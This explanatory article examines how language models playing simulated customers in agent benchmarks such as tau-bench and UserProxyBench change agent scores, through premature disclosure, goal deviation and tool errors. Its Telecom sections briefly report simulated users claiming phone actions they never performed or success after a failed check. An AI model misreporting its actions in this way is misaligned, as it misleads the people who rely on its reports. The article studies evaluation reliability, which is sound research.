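# How LLM-simulated users affect the results of agent evaluations

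## How a simulated user takes part in an agent benchmark

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as converse. A customer-service agent, for example, follows the instructions of the company that deploys it, talks with a customer, and calls software tools to look up or change records. To test such agents, many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring) have a second language model play the customer, following written instructions. This simulated customer is called the simulated user, and the underlying model, such as GPT-4.1, is called the user model. The protocol is everything in the evaluation besides the agent: the tasks, the user model and its prompt, the limit on turns, the tools, and the scoring.

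τ-bench, short for Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark, set the pattern for much of what followed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, first released it as a preprint from the software company Sierra. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline, where the database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

### One airline booking, turn by turn

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *τ-bench*, print a complete airline episode. The simulated user plays Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20. A private instruction, which the agent never sees, gives her other requirements. She will not leave before 11 a.m., wants economy, prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and takes the cheapest option if several fit. She has three bags and wants no insurance. She would like to pay with two travel certificates,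 but if the airline accepts only one, she prefers to use the larger and put the remainder on a card ending in 7447. The instruction also specifies that she "will not say anything that is not asked".

The agent works from a different document, the airline's policy, which allows one certificate per booking and gives gold members three free bags in economy. The agent must also list the details of a booking and get an explicit yes from the user before making it. It has thirteen tools, six of which write to the database. Some rules appear only in the policy text, so the booking tool will accept a wrong bag count. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

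The simulated user opens by asking for a flight from New York to Seattle. The agent, here GPT-4o, asks for a user ID, then for trip type, date, cabin, passengers and insurance, which the simulated user gives in a numbered list. The agent searches for direct flights and offers two, leaving at 6 a.m. and 1 a.m. The simulated user then says for the first time that it can't leave before 11 a.m. A second search finds routes through Atlanta, two of which leave late enough, and the simulated user picks the cheaper one at $255. When asked about payment, it asks to use both certificates and says in the same message how it would pay if it can't. The agent explains that only one certificate is allowed, proposes to take $250 from it and charge $5 to the card, and books the flight once the simulated user agrees. The simulated user then sends a fixed stop marker, which ends the episode. An episode also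 ends if the agent reaches 30 actions.

The agent never asks how many bags Mia Li has. It writes three in its summary, apparently because three is the free allowance, and the simulated user confirms that the booking information is correct. The private instruction also happens to specify three bags. If it had specified two, the episode would have succeeded only if the simulated user had corrected the mistake.

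### Task reward and pass^k

The task reward for an episode is 1 if the episode passes two checks and 0 otherwise. The first check compares the final database with the one that a reference list of actions would have produced. In Mia Li's task, the database must show a single new reservation on two particular flights, with the right bags and split of payment. The second check is whether the agent's messages contain required facts. In one shop task, the customer, Mei Davis, can either return a water bottle or exchange two other items, and wants to know how much money each choice would save. The agent passes if it makes the right return and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

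Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 does not guarantee good service, since an agent could issue the return without asking for confirmation and still pass. The check also needs every task to have exactly one correct outcome, so the private instruction must be specific enough to rule out any other. If it left out a payment method, two runs could end in different databases even though neither agent made a mistake. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trials with a GPT-4-turbo agent, rewrote the instructions where they found ambiguity, and repeated this until they saw none. They acknowledge that tuning the user's prompt against one agent introduces some implicit bias.

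An agent that books the right flight three times out of four may be worse than useless to an airline, and an average hides this. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. (The older pass@k, common in tests of code generation, asks for at least one success in k.) If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

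C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Take two invented agents, each with four trials on each of two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

For Agent A, pass^2 is the average of 1 and 1/6, because only one of the six possible pairs of trials on the second task contains two successes. Both agents have the same average reward, which is what pass^1 measures, but Agent B solved no task in all four trials. GPT-4o's actual results on the shop tasks showed a similar drop, from about 61% solved on average to a pass^8 below 25%.

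The task and the database stay the same across trials, so any variation in the results has to come from the agent or the user model. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, and the user model at temperature 1. Most of the variation therefore probably came from the user model. If so, pass^k measured how consistently an agent handled one user model's different phrasings of the same request.

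### Why benchmarks simulate the customer

The most obvious reason to simulate users is the low cost. In the original shop tasks, an episode cost about $0.38 for a GPT-4o agent and $0.23 for the GPT-4 user. A year later, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to telephone support, where the customer also has tools. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and user, running every task in three domains once cost roughly $40.

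Being able to repeat conversations matters at least as much. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times to find badly written ones, a total of over 4,600 conversations before the benchmark was finished. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customer instead, and needed 451 participants to cover 165 tasks three times each. A simulated user also lets an experimenter change one trait of the customer while keeping the others fixed. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, list answering what-if questions of this kind among the main uses of simulation, alongside cheap and reproducible testing.

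Simulated users predate large language models. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, traces simulators learned from data back to 1997 and describes a popular rule-based alternative, the agenda-based simulator. This simulator draws a random goal, hidden from the dialogue system, and keeps a stack of things the user still has to say or find out. After each turn, it updates the stack and uses it to choose the user's next move. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) kept the agenda for choosing the move and added a neural network to put it into words.

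Simulators learned from recorded dialogues were less rigid but needed a lot of labelled data. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reported that learned simulators clearly outperformed agenda-based ones on MultiWOZ, a standard dialogue collection. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) replaced task-specific training with a few examples in the prompt of a large pretrained model. Its simulator held varied conversations with existing dialogue systems, though it did best when the user had only one thing to ask for. In 2024, τ-bench simulated users by prompting GPT-4 with a paragraph of plain English.

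Moving from agenda-based simulators to LLMs made simulated users more flexible but gave developers less control over them. In an agenda-based simulator, code determined when the user revealed each detail. In τ-bench, the user model is told to hold details back by a sentence in its prompt, which it may not follow. Balog and Zhai list this among the weaknesses of generative simulators, which invent behaviour and are hard to keep strictly within the limits of a particular person's knowledge or reasoning.

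The method has spread well beyond customer service. Zhou and colleagues cite benchmarks in software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes newer ones for coding and office work, including SWE-DIVE, whose simulated user reacts to changes in the code as well as to the agent's replies.

### Four things "capability" can mean

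Whether a more capable simulated user makes a test better or harder depends on which of four things "capable" means.

One property of the model that simulates the user is its general strength as an ordinary assistant, meaning how well it reasons, writes code or ranks on public leaderboards.

Role adherence is how well the simulated user follows its private instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) measures it with four to eight checkable criteria per task, each linked to a quoted passage from the material that defines the role. A typical criterion requires the user to give a piece of information only after the agent asks for it. Mia Li's silence about the 11 a.m. limit is an example of role adherence.

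Human-likeness is how closely the simulated user behaves like real people in the same situation. Language models are known to fall short here. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes how they default to the assistant's role, writing long, polite turns full of explanation even when the prompt asks for someone else's voice. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how varied the wording of opening messages was. Real users scored 94%, and GPT-4o playing a user scored 74%.

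The fourth is the expertise of the character, as opposed to that of the model playing it. In τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 sometimes plays a 41-year-old office administrator who handles a smartphone with ease, and sometimes a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and finds terms like "VPN" foreign. Barres and colleagues found that agents tended to do better with the administrator, but this probably isn't a clean measurement of expertise. They assigned the characters to tasks at random, so the two faced different problems. The administrator also gives detailed feedback on every step, while the librarian shares information only when asked.

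The librarian example shows that a simulated user can easily do well on one of the four and badly on another. If the agent tells her to reset her APN settings and the simulated user does so at once without a question, the model has shown knowledge of phones but played the part badly. If it instead replies with three courteous, well-punctuated sentences explaining that it is confused, it has followed its instructions, but few flustered people write like that. A real person given the same script might sound natural but blurt out something the script said to hold back.

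A model's place on a leaderboard is poor evidence of how well it will play a customer. Naous and colleagues conclude that "better assistants yield worse simulators", although the only assistants they prompted to play users were GPT-4o and two small Llama models. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 user models with human participants and found that stronger models resembled people more closely within the GPT series, but not reliably outside it. The two results don't quite agree on whether stronger models make better or worse simulated users.

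### The simulated user as part of the instrument

An agent can earn a task reward only by interacting with the simulated user, which controls what facts the agent receives and when, and accepts or rejects its proposals. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes this in terms of software testing. The benchmark's tasks are the test cases, the simulated user generates the test inputs, and the reward function determines the result. The simulated user is thus "part of the measuring apparatus", and the success rate depends on the whole setup.

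With the rest of the protocol fixed, the average task reward is a function R(a, u) of the agent a and the simulated user u. An experiment with one user model measures R(a, u) only for that u. A table that lists agents and their scores can lead readers to interpret each score as R(a), a property of the agent alone.

Published results mostly take the second form. The main results table in the τ-bench paper has a row for each agent model, and GPT-4, the user model for all of them, appears in the description of the method. *TAU-bench Retail*, a public leaderboard, also ranks entries by agent and model. Sierra reports that τ-bench scores now feature in model releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but complains in its *τ-Bench leaderboard* announcement that developers rarely share the prompts and experimental setups behind such results. Sierra's own leaderboard links each entry to experiment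 data and full transcripts, so readers can at least see both sides of the conversation.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users can reason poorly or approve a bad suggestion, but so can real customers, and they argue that "the onus is on the agents to handle diverse users". This is a reasonable standard for agents, but a weaker defense of the benchmark score, because one user model's mistakes may not resemble those of real customers, and another user model may make different ones.

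Parts of a benchmark other than the simulated user can also change its results. Chen found that τ-bench's reward function resets the database to the reference solution and never restores it. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own runner, which records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's test software scored each episode a second time after the conversation had ended, so it gave agents credit for a database they had not produced. Correcting the error over 4,320 episodes cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points across agents. Changing the language the simulated user spoke made no clear difference to overall success, but it changed the rate at which one agent's conversations broke down by a factor of two to ten.

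## How much the simulated user tells, and when

A customer-service agent has to notice which details it lacks, ask for them, and use each answer to decide what to look up or ask next. If the simulated user volunteers those details, the agent can skip that work. Barres and colleagues therefore told every simulated user in τ²-bench to "wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it," and premature disclosure means breaking that rule.

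### Two openings to the same kind of call

Barres and colleagues present a telephone-support episode in which the simulated user plays John Smith, whose phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card has come loose. The simulated user first says only that the phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours, and gives a name and number only after the agent asks for something to identify the account. The agent then looks up the account and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether any signal bars are visible.

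The simulated user now runs a check on its mock phone. The result shows an invalid SIM card, but the simulated user reports only the two things the agent asked about. So the agent has the user switch off airplane mode and learns that there is still no signal. It then asks about the SIM card and has the user reseat it, which fixes the phone.

In *UserProxyBench*, Qwen3.6-35B played the same customer and said in its opening turn, "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent could go straight to the account, so the call no longer tested whether it would ask who was calling. A simulated user could also give away the diagnosis. If the first John Smith had read out the whole phone check, the agent would have known about the SIM card before dealing with airplane mode.

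Withholding a constraint can affect the result more than withholding a name. In one τ²-bench shop task, Ivan Hernandez wants to cancel an air purifier. If the shop can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. Under his instructions, he raises each point only after the agent refuses the one before. An agent that cancels the order at his second request, without first saying where the refund will go, may do something he didn't want. If he had listed every condition in his first message, the same agent would have seen the gift card condition before cancelling.

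The shop's policy offers some protection, because the agent must confirm a customer's identity by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. But if the customer volunteers an email address, the agent doesn't have to ask for it.

Real customers seem to volunteer less information than simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues contrast a simulator that opens with a full name, email address, order number and date with a person who asks for help with "a return under Sarah". Gul, Laban and colleagues likewise describe GPT-5.6 Sol's messages as unusually exhaustive when it plays a user, in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026). In tests of medical agents, a simulated patient who lists every symptom at once would spare the agent from taking a history.

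### Measuring whether the user kept to its instructions

Ashish Jain and Armaan Sandhu, who built UserProxyBench, measured how often simulated users break their instructions and whether the agent's score reflects these violations. They paired one agent, GPT-5.5, with seven user models on 375 tasks from τ²-bench: 114 in telecom support, 114 in online shopping, 50 in airline service and 97 in banking. Each model played the user once per task.

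Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria for each task from the user's private instructions, the general rules, the list of user tools and one sample conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria. Opus 4.8 then graded the episodes one criterion at a time, without seeing which model had played the user.

The criteria cover four families of failure:

- Premature disclosure: volunteering a fact, pre-empting the agent's diagnosis, or reciting the private instructions all at once.
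- Groundedness: stating something without support, such as an invented phone setting or an action the user never took.
- Goal deviation: stopping too early, abandoning the goal, or accepting an outcome that the instructions forbid.
- Missed information: withholding something the agent did ask for, or skipping an action it requested.

The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of episodes in which the simulated user met every criterion that applied. For episode i, with m applicable criteria,

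f_i = 1 if all m criteria pass, and 0 otherwise,

UFS = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_N) / N.

This measure is strict: tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, and a simulated user with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of six criteria would score only about .74. It also measures role adherence, not human-likeness, so a chatty opening counts as a failure even though some real customers might use one.

Jain and Sandhu obtained the results below. Cost covers the user model only, and the means give each of the four domains equal weight.

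| User model | Cost per episode | Mean task reward | Mean UFS | Telecom reward | Telecom UFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.0558 | .796 | .864 | .965 | .711 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.1841 | .784 | .778 | .947 | .474 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $0.0249 | .779 | .612 | .895 | .254 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.0175 | .737 | .845 | .912 | .781 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.0147 | .720 | .759 | .833 | .588 |
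| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.0063 | .720 | .752 | .947 | .737 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.0144 | .644 | .599 | .895 | .325 |

The same agent's mean reward ranged from .644 to .796, depending on the user model. The lowest reward came with GPT-5.4 mini as the user. Without it, the range would be half as wide, from .720 to .796. The range was widest in the shop, from .588 to .886, and narrowest in banking, from .412 to .458. In banking, the agent failed more than half the tasks with every user model.

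The agent's reward is a poor guide to how faithfully the simulated user follows its instructions. Qwen3.6-35B, as the simulated user, broke its instructions in roughly 40% of episodes, yet the agent earned its third-highest reward with it. Gemma 4 31B was far more faithful, but the agent earned less reward with it. The simulated user broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the episodes in which the agent succeeded.

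The fidelity score combines disclosure criteria with other criteria, and scores on the two sets had a correlation of only .071. A user model can therefore avoid revealing too much and still make things up. When Jain and Sandhu removed the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 4 26B fell from fourth to last.

### Equal rewards on Telecom

The agent earned a reward of .947 on Telecom, or 108 successes in 114 tasks, with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated user. A developer choosing between the two on reward alone would see no difference, though Sonnet cost about 29 times as much per episode across the benchmark.

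As simulated users, Sonnet had a fidelity score of .474 and GPT-4.1 mini had .737. Sonnet met all its criteria in 54 episodes, and GPT-4.1 mini did so in 84. The agent succeeded in 108 episodes with each of them. At least 54 of its successes with Sonnet (half) therefore came from conversations in which Sonnet broke an instruction and so departed from the intended test. With GPT-4.1 mini, between 24 and 30 did (at most 28%).

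Sonnet can follow such instructions. It scored .912 in the shop and had the highest fidelity of the seven in banking. It was less faithful in Telecom, perhaps because the user there has phone tools, which give it more chances to act before the agent has diagnosed the problem.

Across all seven user models, the agent received a reward of 1 and the user broke an instruction in 39.7% of Telecom episodes. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that the agent succeeded in about 89% of the episodes where the user broke an instruction and about 93% of those where the user didn't. Anyone using the reward to find episodes with broken instructions would therefore miss most of them.

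Some breaches were more serious than volunteering a phone number. In one successful episode, Gemma 4 26B said that it was turning off airplane mode and had "waited a bit", but it hadn't made the tool call to do so, and the phone was still in airplane mode afterwards.

### Why reward hardly registers the commonest failure

Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's pass rate in episodes with and without each family of failure. They did this separately for each user model in each domain, using only combinations with at least five episodes of each kind, and averaged the differences.

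Goal deviation was fairly rare, with 134 failures, but was associated with a pass rate 0.515 lower. Premature disclosure was the most common failure, with 480, and the pass rate was only 0.043 lower when it occurred. The median difference for premature disclosure was positive (+0.033), and the sign varied across combinations.

The way τ²-bench computes reward explains most of this. On Telecom, it checks only the final state, for example whether John Smith's phone is connected. If he gives his number before the agent asks, the phone ends up in the same state, because the number is correct and a competent agent would have asked for it anyway. If he hangs up with the SIM card still loose, the phone is still disconnected and the check fails.

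When the simulated user discloses too much, the conversation changes more than the reward does. Among successful episodes, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions, and both numbers fell for all seven user models. The larger drop in tool calls is a little surprising, since a volunteered name mainly spares the agent a question. Perhaps a volunteered detail such as an order number also spares it a search.

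Conversations also tended to be longer with higher-fidelity user models. Over the 374 tasks that all seven user models completed, the agent's average number of turns had a correlation of .955 with fidelity and .594 with reward. Each correlation is based on only seven points, and the stronger one is partly expected, because a user who waits for questions needs more turns to answer them. Still, the choice of user model changed the average number of turns by 26%. An agent trained with a user who doesn't wait for questions might earn full reward without learning to ask them.

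### Experiments that control what the user reveals

UserProxyBench compares conversations in which the user happened to say too much with others in which it didn't. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) controls the timing instead, by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One of its problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn. A control condition puts the same pieces into a single message, which separates the effect of timing from the effect of rewording.

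Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived in pieces. The models tended to guess what was missing, commit to an answer too early, and rely on it. Newer models have improved only modestly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that the drop had shrunk to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

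Talkative users didn't substantially raise GPT-5.5's reward in τ²-bench, as they should have if it had been this sensitive to timing there. This is probably because a τ²-bench agent has a policy that specifies what to establish before it acts, whereas Laban and colleagues gave their models no hint that anything was missing. A volunteered name and number also provides much less information than a complete specification. An agent that is worse at asking might benefit more from a talkative user, but Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent.

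The amount of information the simulated user gives affects results, as does its timing. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) masked about 40% of the sentences in the simulated user's replies without changing its knowledge or goals. With this masking, a small agent trained with unmasked users scored 12.7 points lower on τ²-bench's shop tasks.

A disclosure rule can also affect which agent ranks highest. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user for companion chat that reveals more personal material only as the agent earns its trust. They then removed from the training data the conditions for revealing each item. The ranking of 12 systems changed more than it did in a rerun with a new random seed, although the systems' scores showed no detectable change. Companion chat differs greatly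 from phone support, but the result is a reason not to treat a small average effect on reward as proof that disclosure is harmless.

### How far to trust the fidelity results

UserProxyBench ran each task once, so some of the differences in its results must be due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The highest and lowest scores from identical set-ups differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even without a simulated user to add further variation. The 15.2-point range in UserProxyBench is well beyond this, and so is the fidelity gap between Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini on Telecom. The 1.2-point difference in reward between Gemini and Sonnet is smaller than that variation, and a difference of .04 on the 50 airline tasks amounts to two episodes.

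Using Opus 4.8 both to write and to apply the criteria is a more awkward problem. If it misread a private instruction when writing a criterion, it could repeat the misreading when grading, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria but not the grading. Opus 4.8 may also have favoured models from its own family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that models tend to overlook failures in their own or their family's output, even when a program can verify the criterion. Jain and Sandhu left Opus 4.8 out of the seven user models, but included Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to the same family. Any favouritism should have raised Sonnet's scores, so it can't explain the .474 on Telecom, though it might have contributed to Sonnet's first place in banking.

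The human check was limited. There were 2,141 criteria, but one author read only ten tasks in full and reviewed 50 other criteria or judgments. Jain and Sandhu also tried a check that needs no judge, comparing the user's tool calls in 658 Telecom episodes with the phone changes that the reference solution required. The user missed a required change in 54 episodes but still passed every criterion in 23 of them. Some of the 23 may not be grading errors, since the user should act only when asked and the agent may never have asked. Adding this check to the Telecom score would not have changed the ranking of user models.

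Whether a simulated user disclosed a detail prematurely depends on what counts as asking for it, so a tool log can't settle the question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audited a simulated user that was told to answer only what the agent asked, one detail at a time. The simulated user volunteered 1% to 3% of the details it gave. But more than 80% came in reply to questions that named a topic without naming the detail, and 20% to 31% of its answers contained at least two hidden details. A stricter judge could have called many of these disclosures premature.

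How often a simulated user fails also depends on the task. In *MultiVerse* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash plays a deliberately reticent user, typically with one detail to hide, and human reviewers found no violations in 97 of 100 conversations. In UserProxyBench, the same model broke at least one criterion in 29% of its Telecom episodes. The two checks aren't equivalent, but a simulated user has fewer ways to fail when it has less to hold back.

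The differences in pass rate are also associations, so they may not show what effect a breach had. Comparing episodes within one user model and one domain removes differences between models and between domains, but the episodes still come from different tasks. If users volunteer information more often on easy tasks, the higher pass rates on those tasks could hide a harmful effect of disclosure. The agent may also have caused the goal deviation itself. An agent that wrongly insists nothing more can be done may lead the user to give up, and the grader could then record a goal deviation in an episode that the agent had already failed. The true effect of goal deviation may therefore be smaller than .515. A cleaner test would run the same task repeatedly with two fixed openings, one with the name and number and one without.

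### What fidelity costs

Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum fidelity q and then choosing the cheapest user model that reaches it:

U*(q) = the user model U with the lowest cost C(U), among those with UFS(U) ≥ q.

The best choice is GPT-4.1 mini at q = .75, Gemma 4 31B at .84, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at .86, though Gemini costs 3.2 times as much as Gemma. Sonnet, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.4 mini are never the best choice, because for each of them another model was both cheaper and more faithful.

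Simulating the user is cheap for a single evaluation. All 375 tasks would cost about $7 with Gemma 4 31B, $21 with Gemini and $69 with Sonnet. Simulating the user during training would cost much more, about $1,100 with Gemma and $3,600 with Gemini for 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks.

Gemma and Gemini differ by 1.9 points in overall fidelity. With one run per task, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points if episodes are treated as independent, so the difference is too small to show which is more faithful overall. On Telecom, where much of the harm from premature disclosure occurred, Gemma scored .781 and Gemini .711, so these results give someone testing only phone-support agents no reason to pay for Gemini.

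## Mistakes in following instructions and using tools

In UserProxyBench, the agent failed far more often when the simulated user deviated from its goal. An airline task in τ²-bench shows how such a deviation can make a competent agent fail. Sophia Silva wants to repeat a flight from Chicago to Philadelphia, this time with a second passenger, Kevin Smith. She wants both seats if they cost $500 or less in total, and otherwise she will fly alone. Suppose two seats cost $520 and the simulated user forgets the limit. The agent quotes the price, the simulated user accepts, and the agent books both seats. The task reward is 0 because the correct booking has one passenger, even though the agent did what its customer asked.

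A simulated user can also raise a poor agent's score. If John Smith had reseated his loose SIM card without waiting for instructions, an agent that never identified the card as the problem could still have earned full reward.

### Critical and benign errors

Barres and colleagues call a user error critical if it prevents the agent from completing the task, and benign if it doesn't. In one of their shop conversations, the agent asked for final confirmation before changing an order. The simulated user said yes and put the stop marker in the same message, which ended the episode before the agent could make the change. In an airline conversation, the simulated user had instructions to ask for a human agent if its outbound flight was unavailable. It told the agent to look for other flights instead and ended the conversation.

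Benign errors were mostly slips that an agent could recover from, such as breaking a turn-taking rule or misstating the status of an order. An error that helps the agent also counts as benign under this definition, since it doesn't prevent success. The number of critical errors therefore measures how often the simulated user's mistakes make the agent fail, but not how often they help it succeed.

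*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) lists more specific mistakes, for simulated customers who need several bookings. The simulated user might skip to Friday when instructed to try Thursday next, or book a restaurant and then fail to use its location when ordering a taxi there. It might also misread a confirmation and try to book the same table again. If the agent complies, the database could contain two reservations, and the benchmark would record the user's misreading as the agent's failure.

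### A phone that only the user can touch

In the original τ-bench, only the agent could change anything. The telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench introduced dual control, in which the agent and the simulated user both have tools. The agent has 13 tools for working with the company's records, which let it look up a customer or enable roaming on a line. The user has 30 tools for operating a mock phone. Half of them read something, such as the status bar, and half change something.

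Barres and colleagues describe this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of several players acting on a shared world that each sees only in part. The state s combines the company's database, the phone's database and the history of the conversation. On each turn, one player sends a message or calls a tool. This action, a, produces a new state s′ and an observation o for one of the players:

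(s′, o) = T(s, a).

On these tasks, the reward R(s) doesn't depend on whether the agent or the user produced the state s, so the agent gets credit or blame for the user's actions as well as its own.

Only the user can make the two repairs in John Smith's task, so the agent can only ask for them and rely on what the user reports. In Mia Li's airline booking, the simulated user only had to say what it wanted and agree to a proposal. A user model that converses well but is careless with tools could therefore be adequate for the airline task but unreliable for John Smith's.

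Longer tasks leave more room for such mistakes. Problems with picture messages take six actions to fix on average, and up to twelve. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulated user has to perform all of them, gets each one right 98% of the time, and nobody corrects a mistake. It would complete six actions without a mistake 89% of the time (0.98^6) and twelve 78% of the time. In practice, fewer tasks should fail because an agent can ask the user to check again, but a user who wrongly reports success gives the agent no reason to ask.

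Some evidence suggests that the choice of user model matters more when the user has tools. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a technical report on a Korean model, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 as the user raised the model's score from 65.1 to 92.3 in telecom, where the user has tools, but left it at 58.0 in airline, where the user has none. But in a similar comparison in *Rufus-Air* (2026), the largest change was 23.7 points in the retail domain, where the user also has no tools. Tools give a weak user model more ways to distort an agent's score, but it can evidently distort the score substantially without them.

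### How tools restrict the simulated user

Tools also make some mistakes less likely. John Smith's private instructions mention neither airplane mode nor the SIM card, so the user model doesn't yet know the diagnosis and can't give it away in its first message, however badly it follows its instructions. But Sophia Silva's $500 limit is in the prompt from the start, and the benchmark relies on the user model to apply it at the right moment.

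The phone also gives the simulated user something definite to report. When the user reseats the SIM card, the tool returns a status bar showing full signal and a 5G connection. If the agent enables roaming in the company's records, the phone changes too, so the user's next reading reflects the change. Barres and colleagues wanted a user who could operate the phone but still needed help to fix it, so they kept the tools' output readable and told the user to act only on request, one action at a time.

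These restrictions only work if the user model calls the tool. It can still write that a picture message has gone through when its last check failed, as Gemma 4 26B did in *UserProxyBench*. *InfoPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, rewrote the telecom user's guidelines after analyzing failures. The new guidelines require a tool call before any answer about the phone's status, and they don't allow the user to stop at a "good" speed test if the task calls for an "excellent" one.

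Telling the simulated user to call a tool rather than describe the action in prose may make a large difference to weaker agents. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) compared two Japanese versions of the telecom tasks, one of which added this rule. The agent gpt-oss-120b scored 79.5 with the rule and 64.6 without it, while GLM-5.2 scored 96.8 and 98.2. The version with the rule also told the agent to ask the user to perform phone actions, and it was translated differently, so the gain may not have come from the change to the user's instructions.

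### The audit of user errors

Barres and colleagues checked by hand 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. Two annotators reviewed each conversation for violations of the general guidelines or the private instructions, incorrect tool use, and unnatural or inconsistent replies. The results are from 2025, and better models than GPT-4.1 have since been released.

| | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
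|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Critical errors | 13 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |
| Benign errors | 34 (34%) | 14 (28%) | 5 (10%) |
| All errors | 47 (47%) | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |
| *By type:* | | | |
| Broke a rule of conversation | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Left out a constraint | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Made up or misstated a detail | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Ended too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Barres and colleagues list three critical errors in telecom in their table, but write in the caption that none were reported. Three is probably correct, since they also give the 6% rate in the text and print one of the critical telecom conversations. In that conversation, the agent offered to transfer the customer to a human technician. The simulated user accepted and added the marker for a completed transfer, which ended the episode before the agent could make the transfer. All eight telecom errors were of this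 type, and they were critical only when the task required a transfer.

The simulated user clearly made fewer errors in telecom. The evidence for fewer critical errors is weaker, because the difference between 3 in 50 and 19 in 150 could easily be due to chance. Barres and colleagues credit the tools for the improvement, which is plausible, but the telecom instructions are also simpler. John Smith wants his phone to work, whereas Sophia Silva has a spending limit, a seating preference and a rule about certificates. Giving tools to the airline and shop customers would test the explanation directly, which they leave to future work.

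The annotators found no tool errors in telecom, which is a little surprising because simulated users in UserProxyBench sometimes missed a required phone change there. Fifty conversations with one user model are too few to show that such errors are rare.

### Removing the user

Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a user, to find out how much of the difficulty came from working with one. In this No-User condition, the agent received a ticket describing the problem and controlled the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower with a user than without one, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to the demands of communication and coordination.

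An agent that explains things badly would produce such a drop, and so would a user who ends the conversation too soon. The agent also gets less information when it works with a user. Without a user, the agent on John Smith's task read the whole phone check itself, so it learned about the SIM card without asking. The ticket also specified what would count as a solution.

The audit gives a rough idea of how much the user's mistakes could have contributed. If critical errors occurred in 6% of telecom conversations, and GPT-4.1 would otherwise have succeeded in all of those, the errors would account for 6 of the 18 points. But the 6% comes from 3 errors in 50 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, and the errors could account for a much larger share. Barres and colleagues didn't audit conversations with o4-mini as the agent.

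A scripted user would help separate the two causes. This program would carry out every clear request exactly and report what the agent asked about. The drop in performance from No-User to the scripted user would measure how much working through someone else hurts the agent's performance, and any further drop with a language model as the user would measure the harm from the model's mistakes.

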